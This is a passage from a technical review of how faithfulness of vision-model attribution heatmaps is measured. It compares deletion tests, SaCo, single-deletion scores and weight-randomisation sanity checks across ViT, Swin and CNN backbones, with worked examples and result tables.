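$$\mathrm{FC} = \operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{p\in S}H(p),\; f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

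Here $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with the pixels in $S$ replaced. Nishankar and colleagues used this measure as one of their two measures of faithfulness. Average scores for all combinations of method and backbone lay between −0.072 and 0.085. A Friedman test gave a p-value of 0.57, so the scores provide no evidence that any of the eleven methods is more faithful than another.

In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues call the cause "architectural rather than statistical". They argue that hiding a high-scoring region barely changes a modern transformer's logit, which leaves no effect for the correlation to measure, but their own results count against this explanation.

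Two results are hard to reconcile with the idea that resistance to masking is the problem. ResNet-50's scores are on average only 0.014 away from zero, compared with 0.025 for Swin-B, even though ResNet-50 should do better under this explanation, given how strongly Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 reacted to masks. The Shapley comparison in the same HiLRP paper fits the explanation even less well. It also masks the photograph, though in whole segments, and it clearly separated HiLRP from Integrated Gradients on Swin-T.

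The settings explain the null result better. Each trial changes 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.45 per cent, chosen at random, so the test never hides a high-scoring region. The average object covers 18 per cent of the photograph, so a typical trial hides about 40 pixels of the object and 184 of the background, give or take 6. Because every trial removes nearly the same mixture, there is little variation to correlate with the heatmap scores.

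There are also only 20 trials per image. When two quantities are unrelated, the correlation between them over $n$ trials still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{19}} \approx 0.23$$

The median spread that Nishankar and colleagues report across images is 0.234. Chance alone therefore accounts for almost all of it, whatever the architecture.

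The published averages are also consistent with chance, but only if the samples were smaller than the August paper reports. With 1,000 images, an average of such random scores should typically fall within 0.007 of zero. The published averages have a root-mean-square distance from zero of 0.023 for ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, and 0.036 for the other five backbones. Chance would produce 0.023 with 100 images and 0.033 with 50, the same sample sizes suggested by the localisation scores. If the samples did contain 1,000 images, the averages would be too far from zero to be noise, and the measure would be detecting something.

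Using absolute values, as described, would weaken the test further. If one region raises the logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, both get a score of 3 on an absolute map, although hiding them moves the output in opposite directions. A fairer test would keep the signs, hide connected patches and use many more than 20 draws. Nishankar and colleagues limit their August conclusion to the settings they tested and leave other settings to future work.

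Their other measure, Faithfulness Estimate, hides pixels in order of score, 448 at a time, and correlates each group's score with the change in the output. It is less noisy but hard to interpret. A negative estimate means that hiding high-scoring pixels tended to change the output less than hiding low-scoring ones. Of the eleven methods that ran on every backbone, ten have positive estimates on some backbones and negative estimates on others. Grad-CAM's estimate, for example, is 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT.

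The test also disagrees with other evidence within a single network. On PVT-v2, Saliency scores 0.228 and SmoothGrad −0.269, but SmoothGrad agrees better with the Shapley ranking. The differences between methods have a p-value of 0.011, which rises to 0.055 after correction for the five measures tested, and Nishankar and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive. On ViT-B/16, RISE and Occlusion have the two highest scores, as one would expect when the test resembles the procedure that made the map.

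### Removing whole patches in order

Removing patches in ranked order does distinguish between attribution methods on a ViT. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) compared their own method, BiCAM, with three others on ViT-B/16. BiCAM multiplies each patch's value vector by its attention weight and by the gradient at the class token, then sums the result over the last eight of the twelve layers. It keeps negative scores, so a map can show which regions count against a class.

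Su and Luo set the 196 patches to zero one at a time, once from the highest score to the lowest and once in reverse. Their faithfulness score is the difference between the two areas, as in the four-patch example. In the table of their ImageNet results, AGCAM is an earlier method that also weights attention by gradients, and LRP is a version adapted to class activation maps.

| Method | Lowest first (higher is better) | Highest first (lower is better) | Difference |
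|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| LRP | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

The methods rank in the same order on Pascal VOC and COCO, two collections of multi-object scenes, but Rollout is much further behind there. On VOC, Rollout scores 0.148 and LRP scores 0.403. Su and Luo report that BiCAM's lead is statistically significant on all three datasets.

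The order of the top two methods depends on whether the test removes the highest or lowest scores first, though. A plain deletion test would put AGCAM first on ImageNet, with 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165. BiCAM leads overall only because it does better when the lowest scores are removed first. The large gaps, such as the one between Rollout and the gradient-weighted methods, hold in both directions and are more reliable than BiCAM's lead of 0.013.

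A random order would score about zero, so Rollout's 0.269 shows that its maps contain some information about where the evidence is. But zero may be too weak a baseline, because deleting pixels in the order given by a fixed central blob would also remove centred objects early. Su and Luo don't report a score for such a blob.

Tests of BiCAM's settings show that changes that improve faithfulness can worsen localisation. The published version, chosen for its localisation on VOC, has an overlap of 0.370 with the object outlines and a faithfulness score of 0.463. Further flattening the attention weights lowers the overlap to 0.206 but raises faithfulness to 0.490. Using all twelve layers lowers the overlap to 0.284 and raises faithfulness to 0.475. A researcher who tuned BiCAM on outlines would reject these two versions, even though they better predict the network's response to masking.

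Su and Luo also show BiCAM maps for Swin-B, but only as pictures, so the ranking applies only to ViT-B/16. The patches they set to zero stay in the network's input as tokens, so the test measures the response to blank patches as well as to missing evidence.

### SaCo compares groups one at a time

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, object to removing pixels cumulatively. By the time a test reaches the lowest-scoring pixels, it has destroyed the rest of the image, so it can't show what effect those pixels would have had alone. In one photograph, the network's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30 per cent of the pixels were gone and hardly changed afterwards, whether the pixels were ranked by a real heatmap, raw attention or random scores.

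Across three datasets, random scores did about as well as real attribution methods on four common removal tests, and sometimes better than TIBAV. Integrated Gradients ranked best on three tests that remove the highest-scoring parts of the image first, and worst on the one that removes the lowest-scoring parts first.

The shape of the masks may explain both results. Random scores and Integrated Gradients vary from pixel to pixel, so removing a tenth of the pixels leaves holes all over the image. Those holes could disrupt the network's output whether the highest-scored or lowest-scored pixels are removed first, which helps a method when the output should fall and hurts it when the output should hold. Su and Luo's test avoids much of this problem because every method removes patches of the same shape, and taking the difference between the two orders cancels the damage common to both.

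Wu and colleagues propose the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) as an alternative. It sorts the pixels by score into $K$ equal groups, usually ten. It then replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour, leaves the rest intact, and records the fall in the predicted class's probability. For every pair of groups, SaCo adds the difference between their total scores if the higher-scoring group caused at least as large a fall as the other, and subtracts it otherwise. Dividing the result by the sum of all the differences gives a value between −1 and 1.

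For example, suppose three groups have total scores of 6, 3 and 1, and hiding them lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group correctly ranks above the other two, which adds 3 and 5. The second ranks above the third, but hiding it lowers the probability less, which subtracts 2. SaCo is therefore 6/10, or 0.6.

With random scores, each comparison is as likely to be right as wrong, so the expected value is zero. Wu and colleagues confirmed this on all three datasets. On ImageNet, averaged over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, Grad-CAM scored 0.114, attention from the last layer alone 0.184, and Rollout 0.245. Weighting the last layer's attention by its gradient raised its score to 0.378, and weighting attention this way across all layers gave 0.456, the highest of the ten methods tested.

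A score of zero for random maps is useful, but it doesn't make the rest of the scale reliable. Three of the methods change rank when the number of groups changes.

| Method | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| TIBAV | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |

Only the top-ranked method keeps its rank when the number of groups changes. ATTCAT, which combines attention, gradients and features, ranks sixth of the ten methods with five groups, third with ten groups and second with twenty.

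SaCo also gives higher scores to maps with more contrast. Squaring the three group scores in the example, to 36, 9 and 1, would leave their order and the network's responses unchanged but raise SaCo from 0.60 to 0.77. Because SaCo hides one group at a time, it can also miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two headlights is enough to identify a car and they fall in different groups, hiding one doesn't change the network's output, and a map that highlights both scores lower. A cumulative test would detect the drop in output once both headlights were hidden.

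Wu and colleagues report that SaCo correlates weakly with the four removal tests (0.18 to 0.22), while those tests correlate at 0.48 with one another. They take this as a sign that SaCo measures something the other tests don't. A noisy measure would also correlate weakly, so the near-zero score SaCo gives random maps is better support.

SaCo has not replaced the older tests in the 2026 work on these networks. Nishankar and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues in both of their papers but use Faithfulness Correlation, and Su and Luo remove patches cumulatively. Wu and colleagues tested only plain vision transformers, so their study has no SaCo scores for Swin.

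### Which scores can rank methods on one network

For a plain ViT, the most useful of these scores comes from removing patches in both orders, most important first and least important first. It separates methods by wide margins and shows when a method leads in only one order. The comparison should use the same patches and filler for every method, and include a random map and a central blob as baselines. Repeating it with the tokens dropped instead of filled would show whether the result depends on the filler. SaCo is a reasonable second check if its ranking of methods stays the same when the number of groups changes.

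On ResNet-50, a deletion test has to start with the random map. If masking by that map changes predictions as fast as masking by the real heatmaps, as it did for Jain and colleagues, the test can't rank attribution methods on that network. For Swin, the best masking evidence so far is the Shapley comparison on Swin-T, which can distinguish methods only when their scores are far apart. Faithfulness Correlation with 224 scattered pixels and 20 trials can't rank methods on any of the backbones, and Faithfulness Estimate is too inconsistent to rank methods with similar scores.

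Even a sound ranking applies only to the network on which it was measured, because the areas under the deletion curves also depend on how strongly masking the image affects that network's output.

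## Comparing faithfulness between networks: design, training and the choice of test

A deletion test can rank two heatmap methods on one network, but it can't show that one network's heatmaps are more faithful than another's, because the area under its curve also depends on how confident each network is.

Suppose a network classifies images as "boat" or "dog", and four patches add 5, 2, 1 and 0 to its margin for "boat" (the "boat" logit minus the "dog" logit). A second network is identical except that its logits are divided by four. The two networks always make the same prediction and rely on the same patches, so a correct heatmap ranks the patches the same way for both. The table shows the probability of "boat" as patches are removed, starting with the highest-scoring patch.

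| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Copy with smaller logits | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

A low area counts as faithful, so the copy appears to have the better heatmap. But a network that tolerates masking poorly will also have a lower area, regardless of the heatmap.

### Deleting one patch at a time

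Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, proposed a test that addresses both problems, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS). They divide the photograph into a 4×4 grid, blank out one patch at a time and record how far the logit falls. They also add up the heatmap's scores inside each patch. The result is the Spearman correlation $r$ between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, averaged over $N$ photographs:

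$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_m\Big(\sum_{p\in m}H_n(p),\; f_c(x_n)-f_c(x_n^{m})\Big)$$

Here $x_n^m$ is photograph $n$ without patch $m$. The score depends only on ranks, so dividing every logit by four doesn't change it, and a correct map scores 1 on both networks in the example.

To deal with mask tolerance, they first fine-tune each network on ImageNet for 30 epochs, with one random patch blanked out in half of the images, so that images with missing patches become ordinary input. An older remedy, ROAR, retrains the network for each heatmap method after each stage of deletion, so every method explains a different network. ROAR's masks can also reveal the class, since a bird-shaped hole still indicates a bird. The position of a random patch carries no information about the class, and each network has to be fine-tuned only once for all the heatmap methods.

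The drawback is that the heatmaps describe the fine-tuned network rather than the original. Fine-tuning seems to change ResNet-50 only modestly. Its accuracy rose from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent, and its probability for the correct class moved by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older CNN. The fine-tuning was meant to improve accuracy with the most damaging patch removed, which rose much more, from 41.9 to 54.0 per cent.

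The ranking of methods hardly depends on the filler (correlations of 0.96 and 0.99 with the rankings from two other fillers) or on grid size (0.90 to 0.93). But each patch covers 56×56 pixels, so the test can't assess fine detail. Like SaCo, it also misses evidence that appears in two places.

### What 23 methods showed

Hesse and colleagues count 23 methods, two of which are networks with built-in explanations. The table compares some of the others on ResNet-50 under three tests, and a higher score is better in each. "Signed" maps keep negative attribution scores, and "absolute" maps make them positive.

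| Method | IDSDS | Single deletion without fine-tuning | Cumulative deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline, signed | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline, absolute | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.273 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline, signed | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Input×Gradient, signed | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
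| Input×Gradient, absolute | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.242 |

Grad-CAM leads by 0.08 on the original network but trails by 0.02 on the fine-tuned one. Its lead may have come partly from how the original network responds to blank patches, but the heatmaps in the two columns also explain slightly different networks, which could account for some of the change.

Taking absolute values of the attributions halves the best IDSDS but raises the score of the weaker Input×Gradient method. The sign matters when pixels in a patch have opposing effects. If one pixel is scored 3 and another −3, and those scores are right, hiding the whole patch leaves the logit unchanged. The signed sum of 0 matches that result, while the absolute sum is 6.

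Earlier studies had found absolute maps better, and the cumulative test in the table gives the same result. Hesse and colleagues traced the disagreement to how much of the image is missing. When they recomputed the heatmap after every deletion, the signed versions of Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients became the best methods in the cumulative test too. The sign of a pixel's attribution seems to be informative when the image is nearly intact and less so once most of it is gone. The August benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map, so it may understate how informative the signed versions of these methods are.

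Smoothing also lowered the scores, from 0.196 to 0.049 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.213 to 0.102 for Grad-CAM++. In the HiLRP paper's Shapley comparison, however, SmoothGrad does better than Saliency on all three networks. These findings can both be true, because SmoothGrad smooths the plain gradient, which is a weaker method than Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM++.

Among the networks with built-in explanations, a B-cos version of ResNet-50 scored 0.314, modestly above the best ordinary method, and BagNet-33 scored 0.797. BagNet classifies small overlapping squares of the photograph separately and averages the results. Its logit is therefore a sum of local parts, and hiding a patch mostly removes that patch's share. A single-deletion test gives a high score to networks with this property. BagNet's score shows that the test can identify a good explanation when the network is simple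 enough to have one, but the simplicity reduces accuracy (68.4 per cent, against 76.9 for ResNet-50).

### Deeper networks score lower

Hesse and colleagues then changed the network and checked whether most methods' scores rose or fell. The table also shows how many percentage points of accuracy each fine-tuned network loses when its most damaging patch is missing, calculated here from their accuracy figures.

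| Network | Accuracy (%) | Lost to the worst patch | IDSDS compared with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.6 | 27.1 | higher |
| VGG-16 | 72.1 | 25.8 | higher |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.1 | 25.8 | higher |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9 | 23.0 | |
| ResNet-152 | 78.8 | 21.3 | lower |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 20.8 | lower |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.7 | 18.2 | lower |

More accurate networks tend to get less faithful heatmaps, which Hesse and colleagues take as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The third column suggests a second reason. If a network loses little whichever patch is missing, the 16 drops in the logit may be so small and close together that small interactions between patches can decide their order. A low score could therefore mean either that the heatmaps misdescribe the network or that no single patch matters much. The second reason doesn't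 always apply, since BagNet loses only 13.2 points when its worst patch is missing and still has the highest score.

The effect of depth is compatible with Cedro and Chlebus's finding that larger networks don't consistently localise better or worse. A heatmap can still highlight the object while its ranking of patches matches the network's behaviour less well.

The ranking of methods was fairly similar across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/16, Integrated Gradients with a random baseline tied for first with TIBAV, and Attention Rollout ranked in the middle.

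None of these networks is a hierarchical transformer. The closest later evidence for Swin is the Shapley comparison that Nishankar and colleagues ran without fine-tuning. Grad-CAM beats Integrated Gradients by much more on Swin-T (0.515 against 0.192) than on the untuned ResNet-50 (0.342 against 0.208 or 0.261). This difference is consistent with Swin's linear readout and noisy pixel gradients, but it could also come from the methods, because the two studies divide the image differently and hide different numbers of regions.

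### Four networks on wafer maps

In May 2026, Jia and colleagues used an ordinary deletion test to compare four networks. They trained each network from scratch with three random seeds on WM-811K, a collection of semiconductor wafer maps with 172,950 labelled examples in nine classes, at 64×64 pixels. They paired each network with the attribution method they considered natural for it. The deletion test set pixels to zero, which represents background on these maps.

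Their "native-readout" hypothesis is that, under a given deletion procedure, a method's faithfulness is limited by how far it is from the operations the network uses to decide. They consider Attention Rollout close to those operations and Grad-CAM, which relies on gradients, more distant. The hypothesis predicts that rollout on a ViT will score best, whatever the networks' accuracy. It also predicts that the gaps between networks will shrink under a method that ignores their internals, and that Grad-CAM will work well on Swin even though Swin is a transformer.

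| Network and method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion, own method | Deletion, random order | Deletion, RISE | Deletion with blur, own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.799 | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.822 | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

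Lower deletion scores are better. The first two numerical columns average three seeds, and the others come from one.

Rollout on the ViT has the lowest score in eight of the nine classes and with every seed. The ranking also holds on the 140 test wafers that all four networks classify correctly, so the ViT's lower accuracy doesn't explain its lead.

The main comparison changes both the network and the method, so it can't separate their effects. When RISE is used on all four networks, the scores fall to between 0.091 and 0.130, which shows that the ViT isn't inherently easier to explain. RISE has an advantage because, like the deletion test, it sets pixels to zero, using 4,000 random masks per wafer. Even so, it finds pixels in every network whose removal quickly lowers the prediction. The CNNs' scores near 0.5 are therefore due to the failure of the Grad-CAM maps, not to CNNs resisting deletion.

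The evidence that Swin suits Grad-CAM is weaker. With the seed Jia and colleagues used for the random-order test, Swin's Grad-CAM map scored 0.440 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with 0.475 for a random order. On insertion, where higher is better, it scored 0.448 compared with 0.453. The map's scores are close to chance, and there is no attention-based map of Swin to compare it with.

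The label "native" is also questionable. If it refers to how the network computes its answer, it fits Grad-CAM better than rollout. With Swin's readout, unclipped Grad-CAM can divide the logit exactly, whereas rollout ignores both the value vectors and the class.

### Four cells on a round wafer

Swin-Tiny shrinks a 64×64 image by a factor of 32, so its final feature map has 2×2 cells, compared with 16×16 for the ViT. Grad-CAM can therefore produce only four different scores per wafer for Swin before enlarging the heatmap. The standard versions of both CNNs shrink images by the same factor, which would explain why their heatmaps repeatedly highlight one quadrant.

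Such a map does especially badly on a round object. If the software enlarges the four cells by the usual bilinear interpolation, the brightest area is always a flat 16×16-pixel square in a corner of the frame. When a round wafer fills the frame, about two thirds of that square lies outside the wafer, where the pixels are already zero, so the first deletions change almost nothing. Jia and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. Removing the top 5 per cent of pixels lowered Swin's predicted probability by only 0.034, compared with 0.362 for the ViT.

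Their choice of layer may weaken Swin's map further. They took it from the output of the last stage, and in the standard Swin code the final layer normalisation comes after that point. Let $h_{ik}$ be feature $k$ of cell $i$ at that output, and $g_{ik}$ the logit's gradient with respect to it. Because layer normalisation makes Input×Gradient scores cancel, $\sum_k g_{ik}h_{ik}=0$ for every cell. Before clipping, Grad-CAM scores cell $i$ as

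$$\sum_k \alpha_k h_{ik} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_k g_{jk}h_{ik}$$

The term for $j=i$ is zero, so the cell's score depends only on how its features align with the gradients at the other three cells. If all four cells had identical features, the whole map would be zero however high the logit was. A map taken after the normalisation doesn't have this problem, so the experiment underestimates how well Grad-CAM can work on Swin.

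A similar problem affects Jia and colleagues' estimate of how much the native readout contributes. They applied Grad-CAM to the ViT and got 0.492, close to the 0.480 for a random order, and they attribute roughly 42 per cent of rollout's lead to reading attention directly. But they took the map from the last encoder layer, where Grad-CAM produces a blank map if the classifier uses only the class token. Their example of the map is blank, so they were probably comparing rollout with an empty heatmap.

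The comparison of full rollout with attention from the last layer alone is sounder. Full rollout scored 0.211 and last-layer attention scored 0.367, where lower is better, so tracing attention through all twelve layers helps on these wafers.

### A different fill and a different task

When Jia and colleagues blurred the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's advantage disappeared. The two CNNs moved ahead of the two transformers, but only ResNet-18 stood out, at 0.559, and the other three networks were within 0.02 of one another. Jia and colleagues describe the order as reversed in their abstract, though it isn't an exact reversal.

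They suggest that blurring leaves part of a small defect in the image by mixing it with neighbouring pixels, so even a map that marks the defect precisely scores poorly. This is plausible, but there is no random-order score for blurred pixels to show how much of the evidence remains. Both deletion results are valid, but they measure different things, and zero is the only replacement value of the two with a natural meaning on a wafer map.

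Jia and colleagues also tested ImageNet-pretrained networks on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of products and materials. The networks had to label each photograph "good" or "defective", and the test used 200 defective ones and a single seed. When each network was explained with its own method, ResNet-18 now had the best deletion score (0.413), followed by Swin (0.509), DenseNet121 (0.671) and the ViT (0.770). With RISE, the networks' scores were no longer similar, ranging from 0.656 to 0.938. Jia and colleagues propose that the pretrained networks had learned different kinds of features.

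A simpler explanation is that, in defect detection, a blacked-out patch on a product can itself look like damage, so the probability of "defective" may stay high whichever pixels the test deletes. RISE's scores on the two CNNs fit this explanation. Its deletion areas were 0.886 and 0.938 and its insertion areas were 0.905 and 0.937, so the probability stayed high both as pixels were removed and as they were restored. A random-order baseline would show whether the test measured anything about the heatmaps.

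If the masks did look like defects, the MVTec results neither support nor refute the hypothesis. The ViT's rollout maps overlapped most with the outlined defects (0.244, against 0.102 to 0.141 for the others) despite having the worst deletion score. Jia and colleagues take this to mean that its attention locates the defect without ranking the pixels the network uses, but a faulty deletion test would give the same result.

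### The same design with different training

*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) comes closer to varying training alone. It compares three plain vision transformers with different pretraining and a Swin-Tiny, all fine-tuned to classify blood cells and breast ultrasound images. ViT-Base had ordinary supervised pretraining, DeiT-Tiny used a training recipe for smaller datasets, and DINO ViT-Small learned without labels by matching different views of the same image. The table gives deletion scores first (lower is better), then insertion scores (higher is better). The rollout variant weights attention by gradients.

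| Network | Blood cells, Grad-CAM | Blood cells, rollout | Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | Ultrasound, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.60 / 0.44 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.38 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.62 |
| DINO ViT-Small | 0.27 / 0.75 | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.82 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.50 |

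Grad-CAM on DINO clearly performs best in both tasks, with the lowest deletion area and the highest insertion area. Confidence can't explain this, because a less confident network would have lower areas in both tests. Size doesn't easily explain it either, since the DINO network is larger than DeiT-Tiny and smaller than ViT-Base. Accuracy doesn't predict the result, since DINO was the least accurate of the four networks on blood cells, at 96.97 per cent. Pretraining is the most likely cause, but the study has only one network of each kind and doesn't separate the effects of size and training.

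Barekatain and Glocker also conclude that Grad-CAM beats rollout on every architecture, but in their own results rollout has the lower (better) deletion score on ViT-Base and Swin-Tiny in both tasks.

If both tests fill the hidden pixels the same way, an uninformative map should produce about equal deletion and insertion areas. Rollout's two areas are never more than 0.09 apart, so it seems to reveal little about any of these networks. Grad-CAM on Swin does even worse on blood cells, where the prediction mostly holds when the pixels Grad-CAM ranks highest are removed. The method description mentions only "a selected transformer layer", so a poor choice of layer could be responsible, as on the wafers.

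In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues use 30 images to compare six public ViT-B checkpoints that differ in pretraining. They report that the training objective "rather than the architecture" determines what counts as explanatory for a network. The experiment can show that training matters, but not that it matters more than architecture, because all six checkpoints have the same architecture. Their method can also explain a network's own training objective instead of a class logit. If the explained quantity differs between checkpoints, the maps should differ even where the features are similar.

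The HiLRP paper's main benchmark gives a more direct indication. HiLRP's Pointing Game score is 0.70 on ViT-B and 0.90 on DeiT-B, which again share a design. With about 100 images each, sampling error alone can't explain the gap, but the Pointing Game measures localisation rather than faithfulness.

### How the classifier's loss changes the map

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of training more strictly than any of these comparisons. They freeze the backbone and train only a new classifier, once with cross-entropy loss and once with binary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy applies a softmax to the logits and so compares the classes with one another, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

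Cross-entropy leaves part of the classifier undetermined. Let $a$ be the backbone's features and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$. Adding the same vector $\Delta$ to every class's weights raises every logit by the same amount, $\Delta^{\top}a$, and the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{(w_c+\Delta)^{\top}a}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k+\Delta)^{\top}a}} = \frac{e^{w_c^{\top}a}}{\sum_k e^{w_k^{\top}a}}$$

Suppose a classifier sums the evidence from two cells, and $\Delta$ adds 4 to the second cell's evidence for every class. The predictions and the loss stay the same, but the heatmap of a single logit can change completely.

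| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Boat", original | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| "Dog", original | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.12 |
| "Boat", shifted | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.88 |
| "Dog", shifted | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.12 |

The brightest cell for "boat" moves from cell 1 to cell 2, although cell 2 favours neither class. Each map correctly divides its own logit between the cells. A heatmap of the difference between the two logits avoids the problem because it scores cell 1 at 2 and cell 2 at 0 for both classifiers.

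Gairola and colleagues constructed two equivalent classifiers of this kind and explained both with relevance propagation. On a collage of photographs from different classes, one classifier's maps put 65.7 per cent of their positive score on the correct photograph, while the other's put 11.9 per cent there. This shows that such a gap is possible, but it doesn't measure how far two normally trained classifiers would differ. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, the updates to the classes' weights sum to zero, so the component that all classes share keeps its initial value and stays small if it starts small.

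Comparing the two losses therefore gives better evidence of a practical effect. Binary cross-entropy penalises a shared increase in the logits of the wrong classes, so it doesn't leave $\Delta$ free. On frozen DINO features, it gave B-cos and relevance-propagation maps that localised better and did better in a pixel-deletion test. The team reports similar gains across several kinds of pretraining, on both CNNs and vision transformers. Replacing the linear classifier with a three-layer one improved localisation further. However, the two losses produce classifiers with different predictions, so removing the free shift may not account for the whole gain.

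The same algebra affects how to read deletion tests. In the shifted classifier, hiding cell 2 lowers the "boat" logit by 5 but leaves the probability at 0.88. Hiding cell 1 lowers the logit by 3 but cuts the probability to 0.50. A map that highlights cell 2 would therefore score well on a test that measures the logit and poorly on one that measures the probability. Hesse and colleagues found that heatmaps of the probability score worse than heatmaps of the logit for almost every method, but their test measures falls in the logit, so it favours logit maps.

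### What can be put down to design

Some differences between networks follow from their equations and would hold for any trained weights. For example, Grad-CAM gives a blank map when applied to a ViT's final patch tokens. The blank map depends on the layer the user chooses as well as the network's design, so choosing a better layer can remove it.

The most controlled evidence on size comes from the ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, which share the same overall plan. Removing batch normalisation is a less controlled test of design, because networks without it also need a different initialisation. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 differ in design, number of parameters and training recipe, so we can't conclude that attention caused the lower scores Hesse and colleagues found for the ViT.

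Training alone can change a heatmap, as the frozen backbones show, so comparing any single pair of public checkpoints gives weak evidence about architecture. In the wafer study, all four networks learned from the same data and all the heatmaps came from RISE, but the networks ranged from 5.4 to 27.5 million parameters and used different training settings.

Preprocessing is a smaller concern in the studies that trained or fine-tuned their own networks, because those networks could adapt to the images they received. It matters more for frozen checkpoints, including those in the August benchmark, where the normalisation is in doubt.

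To isolate the effect of Swin's windows and merging, researchers would need to train a Swin and a plain ViT of similar size on the same data, with the same classifier and loss. They could then fine-tune both on single deletions and take each heatmap from a layer where the attribution method is valid. None of these studies does this, so the effect of Swin's design on faithfulness has not been measured separately from the effects of training and layer choice.

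## Randomising the weights: what the sanity check shows

A randomisation test changes only a network's weights, whereas a comparison of two public checkpoints varies the design, the training and the weights together. A researcher computes a heatmap for a trained network, replaces some or all of the learned weights with random numbers, and computes the heatmap again for the same photograph. The researcher then measures how similar the two maps are. If the heatmap reflects what the network learned, it should change when the weights are randomised.

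The sanity check doesn't require object outlines or hide any part of the image. It also catches errors that localisation tests miss. For example, the Gaussian blob that got a perfect Pointing Game score would fail the check, because it stays the same when the weights change.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started at the classifier and worked down towards the image, randomising one more layer or block at each step until the whole network was random. In the independent version, they randomised a single layer and left the rest as trained, which shows how much a heatmap depends on that layer. Their main network was Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten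 digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes).

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests the effect of the labels by shuffling them and training a new network until it reproduces more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only memorise, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If its heatmaps match those of a properly trained network, they can't be showing how images relate to labels. This comparison is more realistic than one with random weights because both networks have learned their weights, but it requires training a second network for every architecture. The published results are for MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

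Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with the Spearman rank correlation of the pixel scores, using both signed and absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps patch by patch, and the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the direction of local edges. All of these measures equal 1 for identical maps.

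### Which methods failed in 2018

Guided backpropagation failed the check most clearly. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU (the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero), which gives clean, sharp maps. These maps hardly changed even when every weight in Inception v3 was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed, while saliency maps and Grad-CAM passed.

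For Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, the result depended on how the maps from before and after randomisation were compared. A bird was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, and SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values all stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Using only absolute values, as Nishankar and colleagues did in their August benchmark, therefore discards the signs, which are the part of the map that responds to the weights.

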